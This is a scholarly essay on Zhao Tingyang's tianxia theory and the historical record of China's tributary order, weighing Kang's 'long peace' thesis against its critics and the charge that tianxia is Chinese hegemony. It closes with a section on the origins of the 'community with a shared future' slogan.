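*War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy* (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) reports that Vietnam, the highest-ranked country in Southeast Asia, sent 74 missions to the Ming and 42 to the Qing up to 1839, about one every four years. A mission could include hundreds of people and usually spent six months in Beijing. High rank brought more frequent missions and better trading privileges.

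The tribute system was openly unequal, since a king could never address the emperor as an equal, but in practice it left him free to run his own country. Kings could have several motives for taking part. The early Ming allowed foreign trade only through tribute missions, and in the early 1400s the Japanese shogun Ashikaga Yoshimitsu, who needed the income from trade, signed himself "subject, the king of Japan". Later generations of the Japanese elite denounced him for it. His signature shows that he found tribute worthwhile, but it doesn't show that he believed in the emperor's authority.

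### Counting the wars

The best evidence for a peaceful hierarchy comes from the political scientist David Kang. In *Why was there no religious war in premodern East Asia?* (2014), he found only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841, the Ming invasion of Vietnam (1407–1428) and the Japanese invasion of Korea (1592–1598). In Europe, by contrast, wars destroyed more than 90% of states between 1450 and 1900, according to Turchin's *Pax Sinica AD 1368-1841*, a review of an earlier book by Kang.

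Kang worked mainly from two chronologies of war, one Chinese and one Korean, that military historians had compiled from court annals. Their entries range from full invasions to incidents in which nobody fought, so he did not treat each entry as a war. Modern datasets often count a conflict as a war only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, but the annals rarely report deaths. In the later study of Vietnam, Kang and colleagues therefore counted an event as interstate war if, in their reading of the annals, it involved an attempt at conquest or a major mobilization. They also classified China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan as emerging national states, and Mongols, Tibetans and other Central Asian peoples as nomads.

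The sorting has a large effect. Kang records 331 uses of force between China and outsiders from 1368 to 1841. Of these, 244 were clashes with Central Asian peoples, 61 were pirate raids, and only 26 were battles with other East Asian states.

Hui (2017), in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, objects that Kang applies his categories inconsistently. He counts the Manchus, who founded the Qing dynasty, as nomads when they invade Korea and China, but as Chinese after they have won and moved on to Xinjiang. His list of major wars also omits a Qing expedition to Vietnam in 1788, which ended in defeat, although Kang and colleagues coded that fighting as a war in 2018. Kang's Korean figures raise a similar problem, because 75 of their 175 incidents of "inter-state war" come from the Manchu campaigns of 1627–1640, which are not among the two major wars he lists.

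The table, calculated from the dates in Kang's list, shows how much the choice of neighbours matters. It counts every year from the start of each war to its end, so it overstates the fighting in long, intermittent wars such as the one for Xinjiang.

| Wars included | Number of wars | Years with a war, out of 474 |
|---|---|---|
| Kang's two wars among the four states | 2 | 29 (6%) |
| Plus the Qing expedition to Vietnam | 3 | 31 (7%) |
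| Plus the Manchu wars against Ming China and Korea | 5 | 58 (12%) |
| Plus the Qing conquest of Xinjiang and Tibet | 6 | 126 (27%) |

Even the last row leaves out nearly all of the Ming dynasty's fighting with the Mongols, although Kang's data contain 192 clashes between the Ming and Central Asian peoples.

The starting date matters too. Hui points out that China ruled northern Vietnam for much of the first millennium. The Sui dynasty repeatedly invaded the Korean kingdom of Koguryo between 598 and 614, and the Tang destroyed it in 668. The Song invaded Vietnam in 981 and again in 1077, the second time after a Vietnamese army sacked a Chinese city.

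Kang can fairly reply that he set out to explain why certain states rarely fought, so it is reasonable for him to leave out the Mongols. Hui grants that even three wars in 474 years would make the region look very peaceful. But anyone who uses the same count to defend tianxia cannot reasonably leave the Mongols out, because tianxia is supposed to include everyone under heaven. The peace held only among states with a shared culture, and most of China's wars were with peoples outside that group.

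### Respect or cost?

*Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841* (Kang, Shaw and Fu, 2016) attributes the peace to a hierarchy that all sides accepted as part of a Confucian worldview. In Vietnam, the main case, Kang and colleagues found almost no sign that rulers prepared for war with China or joined with neighbours such as Champa to balance Chinese power. The first Ming emperor instructed his successors not to invade Vietnam, Korea, Japan or twelve other states.

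His son, the Yongle emperor, invaded Vietnam anyway. A usurper had overthrown the Vietnamese dynasty in 1400, and a member of the fallen royal family asked the Ming for help. When Vietnamese forces ambushed the party escorting him home, the emperor sent an army of 215,000 and made the country a Chinese province. The rebel leader Lê Lợi fought the occupation for ten years and defeated a relief force of 100,000 in 1427, after which the Ming withdrew.

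Kang and colleagues call the occupation an anomaly and stress that the Chinese came by invitation. But the prince had asked them to restore his family, not to annex his country. Hui thinks the peace that followed came from this defeat and others like it. Each dynasty tried to recover Vietnam or Korea, found the burden of holding them too great, and settled for tribute. On this account, Confucianism helped keep the peace partly by making conquest harder, because Vietnam and Korea had borrowed China's centralized bureaucracy and could use it to raise armies.

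Yuan-kang Wang, in *Harmony and War* (2011), reached a similar conclusion about the Song and Ming dynasties. According to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, he compared Confucian pacifism with two rival explanations: a warlike strategic culture, and structural realism, the theory that states act according to their relative power. He found that Confucian pacifism does not explain Chinese policy. He measured Ming power by troops, horses, grain, budgets and rebellions. His figures, which Hui cites, suggest one reason the Ming did not annex Korea after driving out the Japanese in 1598. The war had cost more than 7.8 million taels of silver, about two years of the state's income, and the dynasty was already weak.

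Iain Johnston's *Cultural Realism* (1995) mainly examines Ming strategy against the Mongols. Johnston found that the ancient Chinese military classics mostly treat conflict as a constant of human affairs and force as an effective answer to it. He also found that the Ming were more willing to attack when they were strong. He concluded that countries may differ less in strategic culture than many scholars assume. Stevens's *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment* (2026) takes a middle position, describing Chinese strategic culture as defensive in strategy but offensive in tactics.

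The Song dynasty (960–1279) is a useful test of whether Confucian beliefs alone decided rank, because its rulers shared the Confucian outlook but had neighbours they couldn't defeat. In 1005 the Song emperor made peace with the Liao, a northern empire ruled by the Khitan people, by agreeing to treat its emperor as a brother and send him silver and silk every year. In the 1140s a later Song emperor accepted the rank of vassal to another northern power, the Jin. Rank followed military strength, whereas Confucian beliefs alone would have kept China at the top.

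Cost therefore explains much of China's restraint, but ritual made it easier to sustain. Lê Lợi offered tribute as soon as he had won, and the Ming soon recognized him as the ruler of Vietnam. This let both sides stop fighting without the emperor admitting defeat. Kang and colleagues do not claim to have shown that hierarchy causes peace. They point out that Vietnam was in a hierarchical relationship with China throughout the period they studied, so they had no years without one to compare.

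A count of wars also leaves out threats. In 1540 the Ming gathered 100,000 men on the border because they disputed Mạc Đăng Dung's right to rule Vietnam. Faced with this army, he had little choice but to submit. He crossed the border bareheaded and on his knees with forty officials, surrendered a little land, and kept his position at a lower rank. Kang and colleagues call this a minor intervention, and since nobody fought, it does not add to the count of wars.

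### The destruction of the Zunghars

The Zunghars were western Mongols and Tibetan Buddhists who built a state in what is now Xinjiang, with farmland, cannon and diplomatic relations with Russia. The Qing fought them on and off from 1690 to 1757. Kang sees the conquest as a matter of security. He cites the historian Peter Perdue, who found that every Qing ruler worried about the threat from the northwest and that the dynasty finally removed it.

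The Qing campaign against the Zunghars was extreme even by the standards of the time. Most Zunghar leaders submitted in 1755, but one of them, Amursana, soon rebelled, and the Qianlong emperor ordered his generals to kill the able-bodied men. The Zunghars almost disappeared as a people. The nineteenth-century Qing scholar Wei Yuan estimated that of about 600,000 Zunghars, 30% died at the hands of Qing troops, 40% died of smallpox, and 20% fled to Russia or the Kazakhs.

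Carl Schmitt warned that a power fighting in the name of humanity will treat its opponents as outlaws, and the Zunghars' fate shows that a claim to universal rule can have the same effect. Once they had submitted, the emperor counted them as his subjects. When some of them fought him again, he saw them as traitors who deserved punishment rather than a foreign enemy he could sign a treaty with. Earlier Qing emperors had settled their border with Russia by treaty, in 1689 and 1727, so the Russians had more protection as outsiders than the Zunghars had as subjects.

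### What tributary courts said at home

Kang and colleagues used a Vietnamese court history to find out what worried the country's rulers. It records 279 violent incidents between 1365 and 1789, and 69% of them were internal, mostly revolts and struggles for the throne. The Chinese state makes up only 8.4% of the participants listed, but that figure understates China's importance, because each incident has about two participants and one is usually Vietnamese. China took part 47 times, more than any other foreign state, followed by the kingdom of Champa with 30.

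The court history may also emphasize good relations with China more than earlier rulers did, because Confucian scholars compiled it between 1859 and 1884 for an emperor who was a keen student of Confucianism. Still, the admiration for China was real. Kang and colleagues quote the historian Liam Kelley, who studied the poems of Vietnamese envoys and concluded that the envoys passionately believed in a shared East Asian civilization and accepted their kingdom's place in it.

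Vietnamese rulers claimed a higher status at home than they did in their dealings with China. Lê Lợi told the Ming that he would be content with the rank of vassal, but the victory proclamation that the scholar Nguyễn Trãi wrote for him in 1428 set Vietnam's dynasties beside China's, with each side's emperors ruling their own land. Vietnamese monarchs went on calling themselves emperors at home and kings in their letters to Beijing. They also took tribute from Champa and gradually conquered it. They had accepted the idea of a civilized centre surrounded by lesser peoples, but in their version Vietnam was the centre.

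Korea accepted its rank more readily than Vietnam did. Its policy was *sadae*, or "serving the great", which Hui traces to an old Chinese maxim that small states should serve large ones out of fear. In 1637 the Manchus forced the Korean king to kowtow to their ruler, hand over two of his sons as hostages and give up the Ming calendar. Korea then sent tribute to the Qing for more than two centuries. But many Korean scholars privately kept dating their writings by the last Ming emperor's reign, and in 1704 the Korean king built an altar in the palace grounds to honour the Ming.

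By Zhao's standard, the Qing had Korea's obedience but not its *minxin*, the people's heart. Koreans were loyal to a civilization that they thought China, the country at its centre, had lost.

Some in Japan rejected the hierarchy altogether. In 1382 Prince Kanenaga refused to submit to the Ming, writing that "the world is the world's world; it does not belong to a single ruler". He was using a Chinese idea, since the book sponsored by Lü Buwei, the Qin minister whom Zhao quotes, makes almost the same statement about tianxia. People could therefore use the classical concept to justify resisting a universal ruler as well as obeying one.

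### Zhao's whirlpool

Zhao attributes China's growth more to attraction than to conquest. The philosopher Roger Ames summarized this "whirlpool model" at the Berlin meeting. In this model, the Central Plains, around the Yellow River, drew in the surrounding peoples through a writing system, classic texts that other peoples could share, and a political theology based on the will of Heaven. Ames dates the whirlpool from at least 3,000 years ago to the fall of the Qing. *Rethinking Tianxia and Global Governance in 2025* (Tang, 2025) reports that reviewers in two Chinese publications worry that Zhao's account turns sinocentrism into a myth.

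The model explains why the Mongols and Manchus, after defeating China by force, founded dynasties with Chinese names, used Chinese officials and claimed Heaven's mandate. Conquest did not require this, since they could have taken the wealth and left. But adopting the centre's institutions let them rule far more people than they could have controlled with their own.

The spread of Chinese writing and the classics does much less to explain where China's borders ended up. One question in ChinaTalk's *Asia's Great Power Wars*, an interview with Kang, is why imperial China conquered Tibet and Xinjiang but not Vietnam or Korea. If writing and the classics had mainly determined which places became part of China, the result should have been the reverse, because Vietnam and Korea adopted both more thoroughly than almost anyone else, while Tibet and Xinjiang had their own scripts and religions.

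Hui's comparison of Vietnam with Yunnan, the region to its north, suggests why. The Han dynasty set up local governments in both places, and both later became independent. The Mongols conquered Yunnan in 1253. The Ming then claimed it as an inheritance, gradually replaced native chiefs with appointed officials, and sent in millions of settlers, who came to outnumber the local people. Vietnam drove out both the Mongols and the Ming. Armies and settlers are a better explanation than attraction for which neighbours China absorbed, though attraction may explain why conquerors stayed in China.

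### Zhao's reply and what it costs

Zhao would say that most of this evidence is not about the tianxia system. He told the Berlin meeting that the system ended in 221 BCE, long before the Ming and Qing. He thinks the American historian John King Fairbank was wrong to interpret tianxia as an imperial tributary system, and that Western scholars repeat the mistake because they know the later dynasties better than the early ones.

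Zhao has a good case that imperial China broke with the Zhou order. A Zhou lord held his state by the king's grant, while the Ming emperor usually recognized foreign kings who had come to power without him. The later emperors also ruled their own country through officials, which the Zhou kings mostly did not. But the break was incomplete, because emperors after 221 BCE kept the title "Son of Heaven", the claim to all under heaven, and rituals of investiture and tribute. Zhao also thinks part of the old order survived, since he describes imperial China as a state that contained the structure of a world.

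Sun Xiangchen, a philosopher at Fudan University, accepted Zhao's dividing line but doubted that much of a tianxia system had existed before it. Clear records begin only after 771 BCE, when the order was already breaking down. The period before that date lasted just 275 years, less than the Roman Empire, and the evidence for it is too thin to reconstruct how the system worked. Sun considered tianxia an ideal that Confucians never realized, and held that the Qin and Han dynasties practised despotism "in the name of" tianxia (translated).

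Zhao replied that the system lasted about 800 years, because even the strongest of the warring lords wanted to become the new master of tianxia rather than abolish it. Counting those years supports his claim that the system was durable but weakens his claim that it was peaceful, since it adds five centuries of fighting among its members. It also suggests that the idea of tianxia gave them something to fight over, because a single highest position is worth more to the winner than the rule of one kingdom among many.

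Ralph Weber objected to how Zhao uses his sources. He thought Zhao relied almost entirely on Chinese scholarship for early history and neglected Western research, though newly excavated texts have led some specialists to call for a complete rewriting of the period's history. Zhao also treats rival schools of thought as complementary, using Laozi to supply whatever Confucius lacks. Weber connected this with his complaint that Zhao fails to separate what was from what ought to be. In Zhao's account, tianxia existed under the Zhou, yet the world must still become tianxia, so he can always answer criticism of the history by appealing to the ideal.

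Zhao answered that the texts people went on reading, unlike the buried ones, shaped Chinese thought for two thousand years. Their influence is a good reason to use them in a history of ideas, but they can still be wrong about what happened in 1000 BCE. Zhao also suspects that Western "China studies" force China into an Orientalist mould. Hui's *When Anti-Eurocentrism Becomes Sinocentrism* describes the opposite risk, that scholars looking for an alternative to Europe's history will idealize China's.

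If tianxia ended in 221 BCE, Zhao does not have to account for the occupation of Vietnam or the destruction of the Zunghars, but he also cannot cite Kang's long peace, the Vietnamese envoys' devotion, or the rituals that helped Lê Lợi and the Ming to stop fighting. Nor can he cite most of the whirlpool, which by Ames's dating continued for another 2,100 years. His case would then rest on the early Zhou, the period for which the evidence is weakest.

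Zhao partly accepts this. He told Sun that the real history of the Zhou is not very important to his theory, that much of the theory is his own invention, and that checking the past is a job for historians. This position is consistent, and it means that archaeological findings can't undermine his three constitutional principles. But it also means giving up the claim in his 2018 essay that the Zhou proved perpetual peace possible, because the Zhou system then serves as inspiration for his design rather than evidence that it would work.

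Zhao's own account of how the only tianxia system in history ended fits Gosepath's warning in Berlin that a party strong enough to dominate the others may have no reason to share power with them. According to Zhao, the First Emperor of Qin meant to restore the system after conquering his rivals. His minister Li Si persuaded him that a centralized state, though smaller than all under heaven, would give him more real power and prevent another war among the lords.

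## The charge that tianxia is Chinese hegemony under another name

Callahan (2008), in *Chinese visions of world order*, asked whether Zhao's theory would take the world beyond hegemony, the dominance of one state over others, or only replace one hegemon with another. He concluded that tianxia is "a new hegemony" that updates imperial China's hierarchical government for the twenty-first century. June Teufel Dreyer, an American specialist on Chinese politics, included the same objection in her definition of the tianxia system. In a 2015 article on the "tianxia trope", which Zarrow quotes, she called it "a Sino-centric hierarchical relationship among unequals", governed by Confucian benevolence.

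If we accept Dreyer's definition, the charge is true automatically. The definition suits the imperial order, but it can't tell us much about a theory whose author says he has taken the hierarchy out. To see whether the charge fits that theory, it helps to divide it into four claims:

- The theory needs a centre.
- The centre would be China.
- An order with no outside leaves nobody room to refuse.
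- Zhao presents Chinese concepts as universal ones.

A political order can have a centre without one country dominating it or members being forced to stay. The European Union has its centre in Brussels, but Belgium does not dominate Europe, and Britain was free to leave.

### Does the theory need a centre?

The Zhou rulers, whose system is Zhao's model, placed themselves at the centre of the world. In a chapter of *Utopia and Utopianism in the Contemporary Chinese Context*, edited by Wang, Leung and Zhang (2020), the historian Cho-yun Hsu describes the Hezun, an early Zhou bronze vessel whose inscription places the dynasty's new eastern capital at the centre of the known world. The inscription also contains the earliest surviving use of *Zhongguo*, "central realm", which is still the Chinese name for China.

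Zhao openly gives the tianxia system a centre, and in Berlin he called the royal domain a "world centre" (translated). He has also argued that the design limited the centre's power. The king had six armies, a large state three, a medium state two and a small state one, so two large states together could match him. This is a real check on the king, but the system still has a king at its centre.

Zhao's defence is that the modern version drops this part of the model. He told Gosepath that he wanted to remove "central hegemony" (translated) as well as hierarchy. But *Hegemony in Chinese* explains that Chinese scholars use *ba*, the Chinese word for hegemony, for leadership that is immoral as well as dominant. Mencius contrasted the *ba*, who uses force while pretending to be benevolent, with the true king, who leads by virtue. Somebody who promises never to practise *ba* may therefore still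 intend to lead, if he thinks his own leadership is virtuous.

Hopwood-Phillips (2025), in *Why “All Under Heaven” is Wrong*, thinks that tianxia's supporters are really offering Chinese hegemony under another name. In his view, they promise that China will never be immoral, which only means that it won't do anything it can't justify to itself. Tang Meng Kit, a Singaporean analyst, similarly worries that harmony can turn into hierarchy when one centre defines virtue.

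The charge of hegemony is a hasty reading of Zhao. In his 2024 Russian interview, he described a system with no single centre, which rules out any leader, virtuous or wicked.

That promise looks harder to keep, because two other parts of his theory bring back a centre. The whirlpool must have a centre, and someone must make the final decision for an authority that can overrule the strongest states.

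The internet's system of addresses depends on one master list, even though people often describe the internet as a network without a centre. Until 2016, the organization that managed the list worked under a contract with the US government. Zhao's network would probably need some central offices too, but they would give a country power only if that country controlled them. The theory therefore needs a central authority, but doesn't need one country to control it.

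### Gosepath and the hierarchy of knowledge

In Berlin, Gosepath objected that Confucian ethics assumes rulers know best, an objection about people more than countries. He considered this assumption essential to Confucian thinking. If he is right, Zhao can't simply drop it and keep the rest.

Zhao's revision removes the formal ranking of states, but it still ranks some people's judgement above others', because smart democracy gives two of its three votes to committees of experts. Zhao told Müller that he wasn't defending a hierarchical society, but said that the views of Confucius and Plato would be unpopular today and asked what better option there was.

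A ranking of experts could also bring back a ranking of countries. About 36% of the researchers on the data company Clarivate's 2024 list of highly cited researchers worked in the United States, and 20% worked in mainland China. If a world scientific committee chose members in the same proportions, these two countries would hold a majority of its seats without anyone planning it. A cap on the members from any one country would solve this, but Zhao's outline of the committees doesn't include one.

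### Would the centre be China?

Ralph Weber made the best case for this charge from the text itself. He told Zhao that the book implies China ought to become the new core of tianxia and lead the future world order. He granted that Zhao never states this openly, but thought the book's whole framing and Confucian vocabulary suggested it. Zhao didn't address this point in his reply to Weber.

Zhao answered this point in his reply to Neuhäuser, saying that tianxia should create a world identity, not a Chinese one, and that the theory's author could just as well have come from Liechtenstein, Switzerland or Brazil. He added that if tianxia ever exists, everyone must own it together.

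In the 2024 interview, Zhao called the fear of a China-centred system "completely unfounded" (translated), partly because he thinks domination no longer helps a hegemon survive. He argues that it may even destroy the hegemon, because people resist oppression and constantly making enemies ends in chaos. This reasoning applies to Beijing as much as to Washington, so it is a better defence than a promise of good intentions.

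His remarks on Europe also support him. He told Ames that Napoleonic France could have become a whirlpool, as could Germany before the First World War if it had carried out democratic reforms. The mechanism therefore doesn't require China, but it does seem to require a big country surrounded by smaller ones, and these examples may not reassure the smaller ones.

An older passage, from a 2008 article, is more awkward for Zhao. He wrote that Mao Zedong's habit of looking at the whole world, and his efforts to unite its people, expressed a tianxia consciousness and were to some extent an attempt to practise it. In the 1960s those efforts included help for communist insurgents in Burma, Malaya and Thailand, whose governments are unlikely to have seen this as evidence that tianxia has no centre.

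The most important critic within China is Ge Zhaoguang, a historian of Chinese thought at Fudan University. His essay "Imagining 'All under Heaven'", which Wang and colleagues include in their volume, argues that the ancient idea separated inner from outer, Chinese from barbarian, and high from low. On his account, a tianxia without these distinctions is a modern utopia projected onto the past.

Ge is also interested in why this utopia became popular as China grew stronger. He recalls that when he visited Seoul in late 2012, a Korean newspaper reporter and two professors asked whether China was still an empire, whether it now wanted the tributary system back, and whether its enthusiasm for classical learning was a kind of nationalism. He takes these questions seriously. He dislikes the phrase "China's rise" and writes instead of a rapidly "swelling" China (translated).

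In a later interview, Ge said that he opposes both Eurocentrism and sinocentrism, so he isn't defending the West against China. He has also planned an audio history of the world with no centre. In December 2024 he returned to China's picture of the world in a speech in Kyoto, *Twists and Setbacks in Traditional China's Understanding of the World*, which discussed occasions when that picture might have changed.

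Hun Joon Kim, a political scientist at Korea University, similarly argues that moral leadership and voluntary submission "turn out, when viewed from the periphery, to be myths", as quoted in Sinan Chu's *Whither Chinese IR*. Kim attributes them to "structural power", meaning that the weaker side had few other options.

Zhao can answer Ge and Kim by saying, as he told Sun Xiangchen in Berlin, that much of the theory is his own invention. This is a good answer to a charge about the past, but it doesn't reassure a Korean reader, because the same imbalance of power exists today and could produce the same kind of consent.

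Some of the criticism goes beyond the evidence. Hopwood-Phillips writes that Zhao won't admit that a sinocentric and authoritarian world system would be so terrible, but he quotes no passage to support this claim, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 interview.

Zhao's theory doesn't make China the centre, but it does little to stop China, or any other great power, from taking that position. Zhao has put more effort into denying this danger than into proposing safeguards. Existing institutions guard against it with simple rules. By custom, for example, the Secretary-General of the United Nations never comes from one of the five permanent members of the Security Council. A theory that belongs to no country should include similar rules.

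### Can anyone refuse?

Zhao's Chinese phrase for turning enemies into friends is *hua di wei you*, in which *hua* means "to transform". *Hua* is also the second half of *jiaohua*, literally "to transform by teaching", the traditional term for civilizing people through education. Zarrow translates *jiaohua* as "coercive assimilation" in a list of what Chinese empires did to some groups on their borders. Callahan has criticized the inclusion Zhao proposes as a kind of conversion. A people might be glad to stop being China's enemy without wanting to be transformed.

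Zhao replies that friends can be compatible without becoming alike. This is a sincere part of the theory, and it rules out forced conversion. But it protects a people's customs better than it protects their wish to stay out of tianxia.

E-International Relations' *Re-Worlding China* argues that supporters of tianxia believe the order already forms its members' identities, and that this "ironically obliges them to subscribe to harmony". If to exist is to coexist, a nation that asks to be left alone has misunderstood what it is. Expecting nations to accept this is a stronger demand than most empires made. Roman governors, for example, wanted taxes and obedience and cared little how provincials understood their own existence.

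Hopwood-Phillips suggests a good test, which is to imagine a different country at the center. During the Second World War, Japan announced a "Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere" under its own leadership and used the slogan "the eight corners of the world under one roof", which sounds much like "one family under heaven". China fought for years rather than join. It was right to refuse, because Japan was using force and because no country has a duty to join an order on terms set by the country proposing it.

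Under his definition, Zhao could say that the Japanese scheme wasn't tianxia, because it never had the people's hearts. But the Chinese showed that it didn't by refusing the scheme, so in practice the definition works only if people can refuse.

Taiwan is the hardest case today. Beijing considers Taiwan a province of China, while the people of Taiwan elect their own president and parliament. Before the first worldwide vote, someone would have to decide whether Taiwan takes part as a member or as part of another member. The principle of "no outside" includes the Taiwanese either way, so it can't settle the question that matters most to them.

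Some of the most persistent criticism comes from Taiwan. In 2021 Chen Yizhong edited an anthology of seven critical essays from the Taiwanese journal *Sixiang*. Li Xin, who reviewed it in Hong Kong, agreed that mainland writers now regularly use the ancient idea of tianxia to legitimize China's rise. This charge is about how people use the theory, and it could be true even if nothing Zhao wrote defends Chinese hegemony.

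### Chinese concepts as universal concepts

Chishen Chang (2011), in *Tianxia system on a snail's horns*, attacks Zhao's claim to have produced a philosophy for the whole world. The title comes from a story in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, about two kingdoms on the horns of a snail that fight a terrible war over land nobody else can see. Chang concludes that the theory neither gives people enough reason to commit to it nor holds together as an argument. He blames an urge among Chinese intellectuals to make "chinoiserie theories" at the expense of logic. Chinoiserie was a European fashion for decorating furniture and porcelain with imaginary Chinese scenes, so Chang is implying that the theory's Chineseness is mostly ornament.

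Zarrow also sees "special pleading for Chinese wisdom" in Zhao's book, and calls it a form of Orientalism. Some of Zhao's comparisons are open to this criticism. He told Feger that Western thought has a deep-rooted fear of the other, inherited from the Christian idea of the infidel, and that he was glad Chinese culture lacked this idea. But even without it, the Chinese state did not tolerate some beliefs, and Ming and Qing law punished the leaders of forbidden sects with death.

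An idea's Chinese origin does not prevent it from being universal. According to OUPblog, the vocabulary of international relations flowed only from the West into China from the 1600s until the end of the twentieth century. "Sovereignty" and "nation-state" were local European ideas before anyone treated them as general. Zhao has also borrowed from the West. He wants Chinese philosophy to adopt individual autonomy, and he told Ames that modern China already contains much of the West.

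A fairer test of the charge is whether Zhao's principles still work without their Chinese names. Mostly they do. Internalization and Confucian improvement both have close equivalents in economics, so someone who has never read Confucius could accept them.

This supports Zhao's claim to universalism but weakens his claim to originality. In the 2008 article, Zhao presented tianxia as a "fourth culture" of world politics (translated), better able to resolve conflicts than the cultures of enemies, rivals and friends in Wendt's theory, which he regarded as Western. If the new culture is one in which enemies become friends, Wendt's theory already contains most of it. As Zhao explains his principles more clearly, they depend less on China, and there is less reason to call the result tianxia.

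In a 2025 article that Zarrow quotes, the anthropologist Allen Chun goes further and doubts that tianxia was ever central to Chinese thought, except as a convenient metaphor for the world. He thinks talk of tianxia overstates the influence of tradition on China's present course, which he attributes to capitalism, the state's role in it, and cultural nationalism. On this view, critics who search the Zhou classics for Beijing's plans overstate that influence just as tianxia's enthusiasts do.

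### Xu's tianxia without a centre

The historian Xu Jilin accepts much of the criticism but still defends part of tianxia. In his 2015 essay, Xu writes that the old tianxia was both an ideal of civilization and a picture of space with China's central plains at the core. He wants to keep only the ideal. He adds the modern principle that all states are equal, so his new tianxia has no centre and no ranks. In return, tianxia is supposed to stop nation-states from caring only about themselves.

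Xu also rejects the idea of a special Chinese path. In a 2012 remark that Hopwood-Phillips quotes, he said that if rediscovering tianxia meant building a culture opposed to the world's mainstream civilization, "we are better off without such an awakening". The new order would have to rest on values that different civilizations already share.

Xu's version answers the objections about the centre and about Chinese concepts better than Zhao's does, but it is much less ambitious. The United Nations Charter describes roughly the same arrangement of equal sovereign states with some shared values, and Xu's version has no authority that could stop one of those states from building a dangerous AI system.

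Xu's plan for China itself is more troubling. He sorts the world into zones, each with its own formula. The frontier regions get "one nation, different cultures", while Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan get "one civilization, different systems". These formulas are more tolerant than Beijing's policies, but Xu assigns the zones himself, and people in Tibet or Taiwan have no say in which one they belong to. Although he removes the centre from China's relations with the world, he keeps it nearer home, where the question of whether people can refuse is most pressing.

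A more recent reworking has a similar difficulty. In The World of Chinese's *Civilization and Governance* (2026), the Peking University professor Han Yuhai presents tianxia as an interconnected world shaped by cultural diversity and exchange. He openly criticizes the later Confucians, whom he considers hostile to change. Yet the original Chinese title of his book, first published more than a decade ago, describes a China that takes in the "four barbarians", the old name for the peoples on its four sides. Taking in these peoples would make China more diverse without necessarily making them its equals.

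### The American tianxia

Another response is to agree that tianxia needs a centre but deny that it is in China. The historian Wang Gungwu introduced the phrase "American tianxia" in 2013, and the sociologist Salvatore Babones developed it in a book of that title in 2017.

Babones argues that the United States now has the position that imperial China once had in East Asia. It rarely annexes other countries, but their leaders look to Washington for recognition, much as Korean and Vietnamese kings looked to Beijing for their patents of office, and it can punish those who disobey with sanctions. Individuals matter as much as governments. An ambitious engineer in India or China may want an American degree, employer and eventually passport, which creates a personal stake in the system. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong has similarly described America's alliances as a tributary system.

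The comparison works well by Zhao's own test of *minxin*, which is whether people freely follow a government. More migrants live in the United States than in any other country, so by this test America has won more of the people's hearts than Zhao acknowledges.

But the comparison also shows that the test is flawed, because people can move to a rich country just because it is rich, and most of the people affected by American decisions will never live there. They follow its presidential elections closely but can't vote in them. Babones sees the American order as stable because so many individuals benefit from it. That may be true, but imperial China also had satisfied tributaries, and the objection to having a central country applies equally whether the centre is Beijing or Washington.

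If Wang and Babones are even partly right, the world has had a central country for some time. The choice is then partly between kinds of centre, whereas many critics of tianxia compare it with a world of equal sovereign states.

### Do the same charges apply to liberal universalism?

*Hegemony in Chinese* argues that Chinese visions of world order repeat the hierarchical thinking that they criticize in American hegemony. All four of the claims against tianxia can also be made against liberal universalism, the belief that individual rights and democratic government are valid for everybody.

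The centre of the current international order is largely American. At the International Monetary Fund, the most important decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, so it can block them alone. No Chinese philosopher has proposed anything so explicit for China. Zarrow reports Zhao's complaint that America uses human rights to override other countries' sovereignty and serve its own interests, and there are enough examples that the complaint is more than propaganda.

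Liberal universalism has its own version of "no outside". In 1997 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the main treaty on civil and political rights. The UN's Human Rights Committee answered that the treaty doesn't allow withdrawal, because the rights belong to the people living in a country, not its government. Few liberals would dispute that answer, and anyone who accepts it can't object to tianxia merely because governments couldn't leave.

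The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is also open to the charge of presenting local ideas as universal. It passed in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, when most of Africa was still under colonial rule. Its defenders can reply that the drafters came from several traditions. The Chinese diplomat Peng Chun Chang persuaded them to add "conscience" to the first article, as a rough equivalent of the Confucian *ren*. Zhao could defend tianxia in the same way if he let others revise his principles.

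The two cases differ most in what a weak country can do when the strong one breaks the rules. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. This was hegemony by any definition, but Nicaragua had a court to go to and won publicly, under rules that the United States had helped to write.

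Zhao's theory gives a small country nothing equivalent. Hopwood-Phillips complains that Zhao uses liberal ideas such as autonomy and voluntary ties as a disguise. But if those ideas are in the theory, Vietnam or Taiwan could quote them against Beijing, whatever Zhao's motives for including them. They would need somewhere to do it, and a world constitution could provide a court without giving up any of Zhao's three principles, provided that no member, including China, could veto the court's judgments.

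## Whether China's official AI texts express tianxia ideas

Zhao's theory and the Chinese government's documents on AI share much of their vocabulary. Both promise coexistence, benefits for everyone and an order that leaves nobody out. But Zhao wants an authority above states to have the final say on AI, while the government treats the sovereign equality of states as the first rule of world politics.

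### The slogan before AI

The Chinese term for the "community with a shared future" is *mingyun gongtongti*. *Mingyun* means fate, and official translators wrote "community of common destiny" for several years before settling on "shared future". *Gongtongti* is the ordinary modern word for a community, as in the Chinese name of the former European Community.

An early official use of the phrase "community of destiny" concerned Taiwan, not world order. In 2007 Hu Jintao, then the leader of the Communist Party, told the Party Congress that the people of the mainland and Taiwan were a community of destiny linked by blood. A government white paper applied the phrase to relations between countries in 2011. At the next congress, in November 2012, Hu called for awareness of a community of common destiny for all mankind. He meant that a country pursuing its own interests should accommodate the legitimate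 concerns of others.

Xi Jinping succeeded Hu at the end of that congress and used the phrase much more often, including in speeches in Moscow in 2013 and at the United Nations in 2015. The phrase was added to the Party constitution in 2017 and the state constitution in 2018. *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, credits the vision to Xi, although Hu used the phrase first. Xi did change its meaning, from an attitude that countries should have to something they should build.

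Zhao's 2005 book was already selling well before any of this, so officials could have borrowed from him, but the early uses don't look much like his theory. A nation linked by blood is almost the opposite of an order in which nobody is a foreigner. Hu also started with each country's own interests and then asked it to consider others, whereas relational rationality puts reducing hostility first.

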